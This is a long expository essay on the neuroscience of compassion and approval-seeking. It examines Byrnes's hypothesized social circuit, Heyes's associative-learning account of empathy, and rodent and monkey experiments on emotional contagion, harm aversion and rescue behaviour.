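The predictors can still learn the wrong thing. A commenter asked why someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first answered that attention would be on the spider, but conceded that it would be on the bike too. He then accepted that the person does learn a little fear of the bike, the basement and the lighting, though usually too little to notice. Seeing five spiders on five bikes would make the fear noticeable, and seeing many bikes without spiders would presumably erase it.

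If uneventful encounters with bikes can erase a fear of them, then in the hospital case the absent friend's name might gradually stop triggering the social attention reflex, since no face or voice accompanies it. The self-fulfilling prophecy would prevent this, because a prediction that triggers the reaction it predicts produces no error, but then the fear of bikes should last forever too. The account needs a rule for when a detector's failure to fire counts as a correction, and lasting concern for absent people depends on that rule. Hearing the friend's voice on the phone would maintain the link between the name and the reflex, but it is less clear what would maintain it for someone known only through letters.

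### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes sorts the rewards a man gets from this circuit by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about him. *Sympathy Reward* makes him want his friends to be happy and not to suffer. *Approval Reward* makes him want them to think well of him and give him credit, not blame. If he secretly pays a friend's hospital bill, her relief can give him Sympathy Reward. If she finds out and thanks him, he also gets Approval Reward. With enemies, the circuit makes him enjoy their suffering and want to provoke them.

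According to Byrnes, the formula can produce a desire for approval, even though it has no term for what the other person is thinking about, because of when the social attention reflex fires. A person's reflex fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face him or says "hey", and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about him. Her pleasure is then often pleasure at something he has said or done, so he learns to want her to be pleased with him. When he instead sees her laughing with other people across a room, he learns to want her to be happy.

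Byrnes doesn't observe that compassionate people are the ones who most want approval, though one might expect this if one circuit drives both traits. He explains this with the example of a woman named Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she comes to care more about being admired than about how people are doing. He tentatively suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may notice others readily but avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming.

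The distinction also helps explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often feel better than they did before noticing the suffering. Sympathy Reward alone would only bring the helper back from −3 to 0. Byrnes attributes any improvement beyond that to Approval Reward. He used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person, but now thinks the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. His nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolized him.

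### What is established and what could refute it

Byrnes calls his general picture of the brain, the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of feelings, and considers the compassion / spite circuit much more speculative. He is probably too confident about the general picture, because researchers still dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch. But several parts of the design have known counterparts. The superior colliculus responds quickly to faces, at least in adult monkeys. In the hypothalamus, separate groups of neurons for hunger and fullness inhibit each other, and Byrnes supposes that groups for friend and enemy do the same. The locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus of about 30,000 neurons, can raise and lower arousal within half a second.

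The parts specific to the hypothesis are conjecture: the social attention reflex, the rule that stops the feeling-predictor from learning, the gate, and the neurons for friend and enemy. Byrnes offers only guesses about where any of them are, and anatomy doesn't constrain the idea much yet. When he renamed the flag a reflex, he also stopped favouring the medial over the lateral hypothalamus, because a reflex sounded more lateral to him.

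Some of the following predictions are Byrnes's own and others follow from the design:

- The detectors for faces, voices and touch should all connect to one group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes suggests finding the face detector and studying its targets one by one. If the different detectors share no target, there is no common flag.
- For a fraction of a second after noticing another person, people should be worse at sensing their own bodies. Without this lapse, the predictor's output would be about themselves.
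- Social instincts should respond directly only to what others feel. Innate circuits have signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones, so nobody should have an innate reward for another person's seeing a saxophone.
- People shouldn't feel admiration and schadenfreude towards the same person at the same instant, though they may switch between them within a second or two.
- People with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes calls this a weak prediction and hasn't checked it.

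A commenter on *Social drives 1* proposed testing for mixed feelings by recording participants' cheek and brow muscles while prompts drew their attention alternately to someone's admirable and blameworthy sides. Byrnes doubted that this would settle anything, because they might be thinking of something else, and a face that looks mixed might be switching quickly between expressions. He doubts most psychological experiments on the subject. For example, if speakers with stage fright looked more at the audience's eyes, he could say that eye contact causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding it.

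This is honest, but it is also a serious weakness, because anyone defending the circuit can adjust the friend-or-enemy value, the arousal or the focus of attention after the fact to fit almost any behaviour. Tracing the connections between cells would be a much better test, and Byrnes hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain within years.

### Objections from readers

The same commenter felt that Byrnes was "adding more gears" as he answered counterexamples. One was compassion for enemies. In a survey in Afghanistan, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replied that people can quickly switch to seeing an enemy as a friend by attending to a different side of him, and that some take pride in compassion. Another counterexample was envy when a friend wins an award, since the circuit should make the friend's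 award pleasant. Byrnes no longer regards envy as a social instinct. He thinks it is the frustration of being reminded of something one wants and can't have, such as juice that someone else is drinking. He admitted that much of this was low-confidence brainstorming.

Another commenter thought it simpler for evolution to have built in responses to facial expressions, including ones too brief to notice consciously. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and that people quickly become aware of whatever sets off their innate reactions, such as sudden noises or a ball flying at their face, so they would have learned to notice these expressions too. More recent evidence gives the commenter some support. In *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found one group of neurons that quickly responded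 more to threatening expressions, and a largely separate group with a slower preference for fearful ones. This doesn't show that the preferences are innate or that they affect reward. Even if people do have innate responses to a few expressions, these could exist alongside Byrnes's circuit, which would still be needed in cases like the friend who keeps her voice level on the phone.

The commenter also worried that if believing "she's happy" is rewarding, people would talk themselves into believing it. Byrnes replied that what people know limits what they can think. For example, someone at a desk in Boston generally can't think that he is scuba-diving off Madagascar. Byrnes accepted that people sometimes deceive themselves about their friends, or look away. But he didn't explain why wishing that Sally were happy doesn't activate the same concepts as believing it. He declined to discuss the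 relevant brain algorithms in public, so others can't assess that part of the argument.

### Could association do the same work?

In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit no special mechanism for matching others' emotions. On her *Learned Matching* hypothesis, ordinary associative learning connects the outward signs of an emotion with the feeling of it when the two occur together. For example, a baby hears its own crying while it is distressed, and football fans see others wince when they are disappointed themselves. Infants can't see their own faces, but they can see an expression that matches what they feel when caregivers copy them. In studies Heyes cites, mothers and infants matched each other about once a minute when face to face, and in 79% of cases the mother was copying the infant.

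This would explain why newborns cry less at an older infant's cry, which sounds less like their own. One study found that newborns cried most at recordings of themselves, which would be strange if the response had evolved for others' distress. Another found the opposite, and Heyes suggests that those babies had grown used to their own cries, which they had produced 30 seconds earlier. She also notes that rats freeze when they see another rat being shocked only if they have been shocked before. That fits Byrnes's account equally well, since his feeling-predictor also learns from one's own experience.

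Heyes's and Byrnes's accounts overlap more than the title of her paper suggests. Byrnes also thinks that people learn to connect smiling with pleasure, and Heyes's point about caregivers fills a gap in his account, because people rarely see themselves smile. Heyes is explaining why one person comes to feel what another feels, and she assigns helping and harming to separate, controlled processes. She also allows that genes may affect social motivation. Her account therefore neither requires nor rules out Byrnes's gate and his friend-or-enemy value.

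Heyes and Byrnes differ about what keeps the link between another's distress and one's own in place. On Heyes's account, it lasts only as long as the two keep occurring together. Suppose that three times out of ten, another's cry comes just before one's own distress, valued at −10. A simple associative learner's response to the cry then settles at −3. The link may last within a family that shares its troubles, but the friend is seldom ill at the same time as the listener, so his concern for her should fade. Heyes accepts that empathy is fragile in this way and cites evidence that it declines during medical training. Byrnes could attribute the same decline to lower arousal or to attention turned elsewhere.

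Heyes describes an experiment in which Englis and colleagues (1982) paired the sight of someone in distress with a pleasant experience for the observer. After 16 trials, observers' faces and bodily responses indicated indifference, or even envy and sadism. She concludes that matching emotions are no easier to learn than mismatched ones. Byrnes's circuit could produce the same reversal if observers come to see someone whose pain keeps bringing them rewards as an enemy. Showing the observers a new person in distress would help to decide between the two explanations. The reversal should carry over to the new person if training changed how observers respond to expressions of distress, but not if it only made them see the original person as an enemy.

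## Animal experiments on catching another's distress

Experimenters can control a rat's past experience in ways they can't control a person's. For example, they can decide whether a rat has ever felt an electric shock before it watches another rat get one. They can also record from single cells in its brain while it watches. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* mentions a meta-analysis of 124 rodent studies spanning 80 years. Among negative emotions, researchers have studied fear most, followed by pain.

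### Fear and pain that spread

In the basic design, an observer rat sits beside a second rat, the demonstrator, behind a transparent divider with holes. The observer can see, hear and smell the demonstrator as it gets a few shocks through the floor. Rats that sense danger often freeze, crouching without any movement except breathing, so researchers measure how much of the time the observer freezes.

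Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, tested female cage-mates this way. Some observers had received a few shocks themselves over the previous two days, in a chamber that looked and smelled different. These observers froze much more once their cage-mates' shocks began, but observers without that experience showed no significant increase. Experienced observers also froze much less if a plastic sheet protected the demonstrator from the shocks, so equipment noise can't explain their reaction.

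Han, Bruls and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats*, used male rats and stronger shocks, and modelled how much each animal's freezing depended on the other's. The best-fitting models were *o* = 0.85*d* and *d* = 0.47 + 0.37*o*, where *d* and *o* are the fractions of time that the demonstrator and the observer spend frozen during the shocks. Together they give *d* ≈ 0.69 and *o* ≈ 0.58. Beside an observer that never froze, the demonstrator would freeze only 47% of the time, so calm spreads too. The link was about as strong between strangers as between rats that had shared a cage for five weeks, and depended little on whether the two rats were of the same strain.

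A rat that is shocked is both in pain and afraid. To isolate the fear, experimenters first teach the demonstrator, out of the observer's sight, that a tone precedes a shock, and later play the tone to both animals. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2023) reviews several experiments in which the observer froze when it saw the demonstrator's reaction, even though the tone meant nothing to it. Observers also pick up how close the danger is. If the demonstrator was shocked somewhere else shortly before the two met, both animals rear up and scan their surroundings instead of freezing, which is how rodents respond to a more distant threat.

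Pain spreads as well. Mice writhe after an injection of acetic acid into the belly, and they writhe more beside another mouse in pain. According to *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy*, this increase occurred between cage-mates but not between mice from different cages. In other experiments, one animal gets an injection that inflames its paw, and a healthy companion becomes more sensitive to pain, sometimes just from being in the same room. Relief can spread too. Science News' *Mice may ‘catch’ each other’s pain* describes an experiment in which two mice received an irritating injection and one also got morphine. After they spent time together, the other mouse behaved for hours as though it had received morphine too.

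Observers seem to catch the demonstrators' fear and then do whatever a frightened rodent would do in their position. Keysers and Gazzola think observers aren't simply copying what they see, because they freeze more overall when demonstrators do, but not at exactly the same moments, and they don't copy the demonstrators' jumps. Observers also hide if the cage offers somewhere to do so.

### Squeaks, silence and past shocks

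Animals can pick up another's distress through several cues. Rats squeak and jump during a shock, and afterwards they freeze, make ultrasonic calls and release alarm odours. Recorded squeaks can make a listener freeze, and blocking a mouse's view with an opaque divider weakens its response to another's distress. Atsak and colleagues found that rats froze no more at recorded ultrasonic calls than at lower-pitched control sounds with the same rhythm, but Keysers and Gazzola cite another experiment in which such calls did cause freezing. In *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, just watching a video of another mouse getting a tail shock changed an observer's pupils. Pupil changes indicate arousal but not which emotion the animal feels, as with the infants' nose temperatures in *Contagious Crying Revisited*.

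Even silence can be a cue. A rat that hears another rat moving about will freeze if the sound stops. An innate detector probably wouldn't treat silence as a sign of fear, since a sleeping rat is silent too. But a rat that freezes after a shock hears its own movements stop, so it could learn to connect silence with fear from its own experience.

This explanation would also account for the effect of past shocks. As in Heyes's Learned Matching hypothesis, a rat that hears itself squeak while in pain could later become afraid when another rat squeaks. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition*, found that past shocks had the same effect in mice, which froze when another mouse was shocked only if they had felt similar shocks a day earlier.

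Observers don't always need past shocks to freeze, since mice without any have frozen in experiments where the demonstrator got 20 shocks. A simpler explanation is that past shocks may make a rat more easily frightened by anything. Han and colleagues' observers already froze up to 9% of the time on average before the demonstrator's shocks began, probably because some fear carried over from their own shocks. To help separate the explanations, Carrillo, Keysers and their co-workers suggest hurting rats with a heat laser, which doesn't make them squeak. If rats learn by hearing themselves squeak, the laser should do little to make them sensitive to another's squeaks, but if pain just makes them more easily frightened, it should work about as well as shocks.

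### Cells that respond to one's own pain and another's

The anterior cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface, is one of the regions that respond to both a person's own pain and other people's. Brain scans pool the activity of very large numbers of cells, so they can't easily show whether the same cells respond in both cases. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for such cells by implanting electrodes in 17 rats that had previously felt shocks. Each of these observers watched another rat get shocks. At other times, the observer felt a painful heat laser on its paw or tail, or heard a tone it had learned to fear. The researchers used a laser because shocking the observer would have interfered with the recording.

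Carrillo and colleagues followed 84 cells through all the sessions, and 73 of these responded to at least one of the events. Of the 73, 59 (81%) fired more when the other rat got a strong shock than when the shock went to a grid beside it. Of these 59, 25 also responded to only the laser, 11 to only the tone, three to both, and 20 to neither. In total, 28 responded to the laser, compared with about three expected by chance, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Carrillo and colleagues call cells that respond both to another's distress and to the rat's own *emotional mirror neurons*. Since the laser caused no squeaking, these cells can't just have been responding to squeaks in both situations.

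The same cells could still represent the two kinds of pain differently. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model, called a decoder, to estimate the strength of a stimulus from the firing of 69 cells. They used only trials in which the rat watched another get a strong shock, a weak one or none. Without further training, the decoder's estimates of the laser's strength had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual strength. The estimates were clearly higher when the laser was strong enough to hurt than when it was slightly too weak.

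In the reverse direction, a decoder trained on the laser failed to estimate the shocks that the rat watched, with a correlation of only 0.13. It relied on four cells that carried information about the rat's own pain but not about the other's. Decoding worked in both directions when Carrillo and colleagues restricted it to the 11 cells that responded to both the rat's own pain and the other's, but this is less impressive because they had chosen the cells for responding to both. The region therefore seems to contain some cells that respond to pain in either animal and others that respond only to the rat's own. In the two-feature model of the by-product account, these would correspond roughly to *pain present* and *pain is mine*, although nobody has shown that a learned reward model uses them in this way.

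Activity around the electrodes fell between the first five and the last five times that the rats watched another rat get a strong shock, but the response to their own pain did not fall. We would expect this from Byrnes's prediction-error objection, since watching was never followed by a shock to the observer. However, the response to the feared tone also fell, even though the rats froze slightly more when they heard it. A weaker response in this region therefore doesn't mean that the rat is less afraid.

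Carrillo and colleagues also injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, into the region in six other rats, and saline into eight more. The drug greatly reduced freezing when another rat was shocked but didn't change freezing at the feared tone, so the rats could still be afraid but were much less affected by another's distress. Han and colleagues report that demonstrators also froze less when their observers had received the drug. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that each rat's fear affects the other's. But the drug silences every nerve cell it reaches, so the experiment can't show that the mirror neurons in particular cause the freezing.

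The evidence from mice is weaker. Ramesh, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity*, found that only 27 of 391 cingulate cells (6.9%) responded to another mouse's shocks. Blocking a pathway from the thalamus suppressed this response in 26 of the 27, yet the mice froze about as much as before. The researchers suspect the light they used to block the pathway reached too little of the region. With only three mice, they could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

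### Pain or attention?

Some of these cells may respond to anything worth noticing. A burn is more urgent than a tone that announces a shock, and Carrillo and colleagues accept that differences in arousal might explain why many cells responded only to the laser. Comparing pain with something pleasant tests this better. In *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Signals Attention in a Social Paradigm* (2020), rats learned cues that predicted a sugar pellet, a shock or nothing, for themselves or a neighbour. Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022), in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, report that the average firing of 139 cingulate cells rose for shocks to either rat, but also rose when the recorded rat was about to get a pellet. Cells that fired more for the recorded rat's own shocks also tended to fire more for its own pellets.

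Other cells responded only to shocks or only to rewards, so the region probably signals both attention and the kind of event. But a signal that rises for both good and bad events can't by itself make another animal's pain punishing.

### Dopamine when another rat gets a shock

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is a closer measure of reward in the sense used here. In the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, dopamine release generally rises when events are better than expected and falls when they are worse. If a rat finds another's pain punishing, its dopamine should fall when the other rat gets a shock.

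Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, found the opposite. They tested eight rats in a similar task. A sound indicated whether a pellet, a shock or nothing was coming, and five seconds later a light indicated which of two neighbouring rats would get it. When the other rat got the shock, dopamine in the observer rose above its level on trials where nothing happened, and above its level when the shock went to an empty compartment. The researchers mainly attribute this rise to relief, because the observer had faced a 50% chance of getting the shock itself.

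The timing doesn't fit this perfectly. The light had already shown that the observer was safe, but dopamine rose only once the shock arrived. Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest that the other rat's distress may have confirmed where the shock had gone. They also acknowledge that dopamine might have risen in response to the other rat's shock itself, and that settling this would require trials in which the observer is never at risk.

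Sparing another rat a shock seems to have some value for a rat. When a rat gave up a pellet, which spared its neighbour a shock, its own dopamine rose, though less than when it spared itself.

Seeing another rat get a reward can also release dopamine, but in an experiment Keysers and Gazzola mention, the release was significant only on the first trial. Vázquez and colleagues add that the observing rats at first made more of the calls associated with pleasure, then more of those associated with distress. The brief rise in dopamine resembles the child's attraction to feta, and the later distress would fit Byrnes's view of envy as frustration.

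### Parental care or early warning

Researchers disagree about why contagion evolved. Keysers and Gazzola attribute one explanation, the parental-care account, to de Waal and Preston. It holds that evolution made a pup's distress unpleasant for its parent because mammals have to look after their young, and that this response then extended to other members of the species, most strongly to relatives and companions. Consistent with this, mice catch more distress from siblings and familiar mice. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal behaviour, also strengthens contagion. Pisansky, Hanson and colleagues (2017) found in *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* that male mice given oxytocin through the nose became sensitive to a stranger's distress.

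Keysers and Gazzola argue instead that contagion serves the observer as an early warning. A rat that becomes afraid when its neighbour does can prepare for a danger it hasn't met. Frightened observers hide or flee if they can, which doesn't help the animal in distress. Reactivating the cells that responded to another's shocks makes a rat defensive even when it is alone. Fruit flies and zebrafish, which don't nurse their young, also catch fear from one another, and many animals flee at the alarm calls of other species. In Han and colleagues' simulations, animals that responded to each other's fear defended themselves more appropriately than either did alone.

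The comparison with flies is weak evidence about mammals, because similar behaviour can evolve for different reasons. Rats' about equal response to strangers and cage-mates is more persuasive, since a response that began with offspring should favour familiar animals. Even mice's preference for familiar animals may have another cause. In *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues (2020) found that male mice caught a stranger's pain after they blocked receptors for a stress hormone in part of the mice's prefrontal cortex. The stress of meeting a stranger had apparently been suppressing the response.

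Contagious relief is harder to explain as an early warning. Greater sensitivity to pain might prepare a mouse for injury or infection, but feeling less pain because a companion has had morphine does not. Perhaps the companion's comfort indicates that the danger has passed. On present evidence, early warning is the better explanation of contagious fear, but it may not fully explain contagious pain. A parent's response to its young could also have developed from an older alarm system.

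If another's fear often precedes danger to the observer, the observer's own later experiences will maintain the link between the two. Contagious fear then needs neither lasting spillover nor Byrnes's circuit. Such fear would also be a poor basis for concern for others, because it should fade once the observer learns that it is itself safe. Carrillo and colleagues propose varying how safe the observer is and recording from the cingulate cortex. A response to another's shocks that falls as safety increases probably represents the observer's own risk, while one that stays the same more likely represents the other's distress. Their own experiment gives weak evidence for the latter. After two extra weeks of getting used to their surroundings, the rats froze unusually little, yet their cingulate cells still responded strongly.

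### Whose distress it is

These experiments show emotional contagion but not empathy, because a rat could hear a squeak from an unknown source and become afraid without connecting its fear to any other animal.

Given two companions, only one of them upset, rodents prefer to approach the upset one, which is some evidence that they can tell who is in distress. Huang, Chung and colleagues (2023) found that groups of prefrontal cells carry information about the observer's own state mixed with information about the other's (*Ventromedial prefrontal neurons represent self-states shaped by vicarious fear in male mice*). Still, an animal can know which companion is upset without knowing that its own fear comes from that companion.

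A rat may also approach a distressed neighbour for its own benefit. Keysers and Gazzola point out that a rat that gets close to a frightened one can smell chemical signals about the danger. In Lichtenberg and colleagues' experiment, rats approached their neighbour more when they themselves were being shocked, which looks more like seeking comfort than offering it.

An observer behind a divider cannot stop the other animal's shocks. It may freeze in the same way whether it wants them to stop for the other's sake, wants the noise to end, or only fears that it will be shocked next. To separate these motives, experimenters have to give it a choice that affects the other animal, such as one between two levers that both deliver food, one of which also shocks a neighbour.

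## Animal experiments on avoiding harm and giving help

The psychologist Russell Church found that a rat pressing a lever for food pauses when a rat in the next cage gets an electric shock. Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* calls this early finding remarkable, but Church also found, in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (1959), that rats soon got used to the other's pain and went back to pressing. He then gave some rats six one-second shocks, each after 30 seconds of shock to another rat. These rats pressed much more slowly whenever another rat was in pain. The effect gradually faded but was still present after ten days. Rats whose own shocks had come at unrelated times slowed down less, and rats that had felt no shocks did not slow down.

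Church took the slowing as a measure of anxiety. His comparisons suggest that shocks make a rat jumpier in general, and that a rat also learns to treat another rat's pain as a warning if it has then been hurt itself. The gradual fading fits the two-feature model, in which the response to another's pain weakens when no punishment follows. Church did not test whether a rat would give up food to spare its neighbour.

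In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (Masserman, Wechkin and Terris, 1964), monkeys learned to pull two chains for food, and then one of the chains also began to shock another monkey in full view. Ten of the 15 monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it brought only half as much food. One monkey pulled neither chain for five days and another for 12, so they went hungry. Monkeys were more likely to make this sacrifice if they knew the other monkey or had felt shocks themselves. The monkeys that went hungry must have found something about the shocks very unpleasant, but this could have been the other monkey's pain or just the sight of it struggling.

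### A lever that shocks a neighbour

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave rats an easier way to spare a neighbour. Each of 24 rats, called actors, could press either of two levers for one sucrose pellet. One lever took about twice as much force as the other. After training, each actor received four shocks in the compartment next door, because past shocks make rats more sensitive to another's distress. It then made 20 free choices, with its cage-mate in that compartment, to establish which lever it preferred. In the next three daily sessions, pressing the preferred lever also gave the cage-mate a one-second shock. Every session began with four trials in which only one lever was available, so that the actor tried both levers and learned what each did.

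On average, the actors used the preferred lever significantly less once it harmed their cage-mates, but individual rats differed greatly. Nine of the 24 switched significantly, using the harmful lever 25% to 80% less than before. Chance would produce about one such rat. Six actors sometimes pressed neither lever, and one skipped 32 of its 60 free choices, losing a pellet each time. The 15 rats that didn't switch were able to change their habits. When the shocks stopped and the less-used lever began to give three pellets, they moved to it about as readily as the other nine. But very long training seemed to make rats less flexible, since 21 rats with about 480 extra trials beforehand showed no significant change on average.

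| What the actors faced | Rats | Significant switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cage-mate | 24 | 9 |
| No shocks to the cage-mate | 14 | 1 |
| Shocks to the cage-mate regardless of the lever | 8 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but the actor had felt no shocks | 14 | 2 |
| As in the first row, but the neighbour is a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Harmful lever gives two pellets, the other gives one | 7 | 3 |
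| Harmful lever gives three pellets, the other gives one | 11 | 0 |

The group without shocks shows how often rats switch levers for no particular reason. The group with random shocks rules out the possibility that a neighbour's distress merely upsets the actor so much that it presses at random. An actor that had chosen the left lever 80% of the time would then choose it only 50% of the time, which would look like harm aversion even though the rat had no idea that it was causing the shocks.

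To test this, Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues replayed the shock sequences that the eight strongest switchers had given to the neighbours of eight new actors, regardless of which lever the new actors pressed. The neighbours froze and called about as much as before, but none of the new actors switched. A rat may find another's distress unpleasant whatever causes it, but it has a reason to change levers only if it learns that its own lever causes the distress. The control was small and also changed the timing of the shocks, which came three to eight seconds after the actor had left the food hopper. Still, it makes agitation an unlikely explanation for the switching.

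Another rat's shock therefore acted as a punishment for some of the actors. Most of the change came in the first session with shocks, when the neighbour's reaction was still a surprise. The rats that switched most also took longest to go to their food after a shock and left it soonest. How loudly the neighbour squeaked and how much it froze did not predict switching, so the differences in switching seem to come mainly from the actors.

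A neighbour's shock was only a mild punishment for the rat that caused it. When sparing the neighbour meant giving up one pellet per choice, rats still shifted away from the harmful lever on average. When it meant giving up two, none of the 11 rats switched significantly. Lichtenberg and colleagues found that rats pressed a food lever less when it would shock another rat, but held back far more when it would shock themselves. Even in the basic version of Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues' experiment, switching was not always a sacrifice, because about a quarter of the actors had initially preferred the stiffer lever and so moved to the easier one.

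Actors that had felt no shocks beforehand showed no significant change on average. They differed reliably from the main group only in the first session, and the researchers urge caution about this comparison. The researchers suggest testing whether past shocks just make rats more fearful by giving actors a forced swim instead. A forced swim is also stressful, but it does not make rats freeze more when they see another rat shocked. If it increased switching as much as shocks do, general fearfulness would be the better explanation.

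Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, where some cells respond both to a rat's own pain and to another's. The 11 rats given the drug muscimol kept using the harmful lever more than the 12 given saline. The drug did not measurably change how quickly they went to their food or how much they froze, although it had reduced freezing in Carrillo and colleagues' experiment. It was active in every session, including the one that established each rat's preference, so the rats may have needed the region to register the neighbour's shock, to connect it with the lever, or to act on what they had learned.

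In Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues' experiment, the acting rats got food from either lever. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later experiment by Hess and colleagues in which rats could get food only by shocking their neighbour, so sparing the neighbour meant going without food. Females tended to give more shocks for food than males did, whereas the earlier experiment had found no sex difference. Charron and colleagues consider the task promising but think it needs further replication.

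### Freeing a trapped companion

A rat can avoid the harmful lever by doing something else, but helping a companion already in trouble takes a specific action. Charron and colleagues credit Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues with the first experiment in which a rat learned to free another from a narrow tube, called a restrainer, by opening its door. Over repeated sessions, rats opened the door more often and more quickly, so freeing the companion must have been rewarding in some way. They did not learn to open tubes that were empty or held an object.

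According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (2020), rats free trapped companions even when a barrier keeps the two apart afterwards, and they do so only if the trapped animal is stressed. This suggests that the free rat is not simply seeking company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants and other animals, describes a version with three chambers. Rats on dry land pulled a chain that let another rat out of a pool of water, even though it came out into a dry chamber where the two could not meet.

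These results make it unlikely that company explains all of the helping, but the same review also describes rats that had learned to free their cage-mates and later opened empty restrainers just as often and just as quickly. Opening the door may have become a habit, or something they enjoyed for its own sake. That doesn't explain why they first learned to open it, but it makes a well-practised rescue weak evidence of what the rat wants at that moment.

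Early reports also suggested that rats value a companion's freedom highly. Rats that could open one restrainer holding a cage-mate and another holding chocolate opened both and usually shared the chocolate. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically by repeatedly offering rats a choice between sucrose pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat, varying the amount of food and how hungry the rats were. The rats worked for both food and company, but the study found no altruistic sharing. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation* (2021) describes an experiment in which the work needed to open a door increased each session until the rats gave up. They worked harder for sucrose than to free a cage-mate or for ordinary social contact.

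Another explanation is that the free rat finds the sight and sound of a trapped or shocked rat unpleasant and wants them to stop. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* (1980) reports two experiments that compared this kind of explanation with concern for the other animal. The results supported sensitization, in which a rat becomes jumpier in general, and conditioning, in which another's distress comes to signal something bad. There was no clear evidence of innate or learned concern, and the paper concludes that rats that help are concerned for themselves.

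Rats free their companions less often after taking an anti-anxiety drug, but this result fits two explanations. The rats may help in order to calm themselves down, which the drug would make less necessary. Or they may share a companion's distress and want to relieve it for the companion's sake, and the drug might reduce helping by blunting that shared distress.

### Mice that tend unconscious companions

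An unconscious animal does not squeal or struggle, so a helper that only wanted to stop a noise would ignore it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, put mice in a box with an anaesthetized cage-mate. The mice sniffed it, groomed it and licked its eyes, but mostly they used their teeth to pull its tongue out of its mouth, repeatedly. The anaesthetized mice got back on their feet sooner than those left alone. When the experimenters pinched anaesthetized mice, pinching the tongue woke them sooner, but pinching the back or paw did not.

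The behaviour does seem to help, but a mouse could do it without knowing that. Males treated strangers much as they treated cage-mates, while females dragged strangers' tongues less. Cao and colleagues' mice did this only to living companions, but *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour towards dead ones. If mice do treat the dead this way, the trigger may be a familiar body that doesn't respond, and the mouse need not have any idea what its companion feels. An anaesthetized mouse probably feels very little. These experiments are good evidence that noise isn't the only motive for helping, but weaker evidence on whether another's suffering matters to a mouse.

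### A vasopressin pathway from shared distress to grooming

These experiments usually leave it unclear why an upsetting sight makes an animal approach rather than flee. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, traced a pathway that could explain this. They injected melittin, a painful component of bee venom, into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not lick itself. Its cage-mate, the observer, groomed it intensively for about 15 minutes and licked the sore spot. When the injection also contained a local anaesthetic, the observer groomed less, so it was responding to the pain, not merely the injection.

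Observer mice that could see, hear and smell a mouse in pain through a divider, but could not groom it, had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood than observers without a divider. Once the divider was removed, they groomed the mouse about as much as the other observers had. When the mice could touch, more grooming was associated with lower corticosterone in both animals. Observers groomed less as the half-hour session went on, but if they then met a second cage-mate in pain, they groomed it for as long as the first, so they had not tired of grooming. The first mouse had probably calmed down.

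The pathway begins in the hypothalamus, where some cells release the hormone vasopressin into the central amygdala. It excites cells there that carry a particular vasopressin receptor, and these cells connect to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with a major role in reward. Geng and colleagues interfered with each stage in the observers. In the table, "stress matching" means that an observer's stress level came to resemble that of the mouse in pain.

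| Manipulation in the observer | What changed |
|---|---|
| Drug that blocks the start of the stress response | Less grooming and licking |
| No vasopressin receptor of this type anywhere | Less stress matching and grooming; avoidance of the mouse in pain |
| No oxytocin | No change in grooming |
| Fewer vasopressin receptors in the central amygdala | Less stress matching, grooming and preference for the mouse in pain |
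| Fewer vasopressin receptors in the hypothalamus or ventral tegmental area | No change in grooming |
| Destruction of the vasopressin cells in the hypothalamus | Less stress matching, grooming and preference for the mouse in pain |
| Destruction of the receptor cells in the amygdala | Less grooming, and less preference for the mouse in pain |
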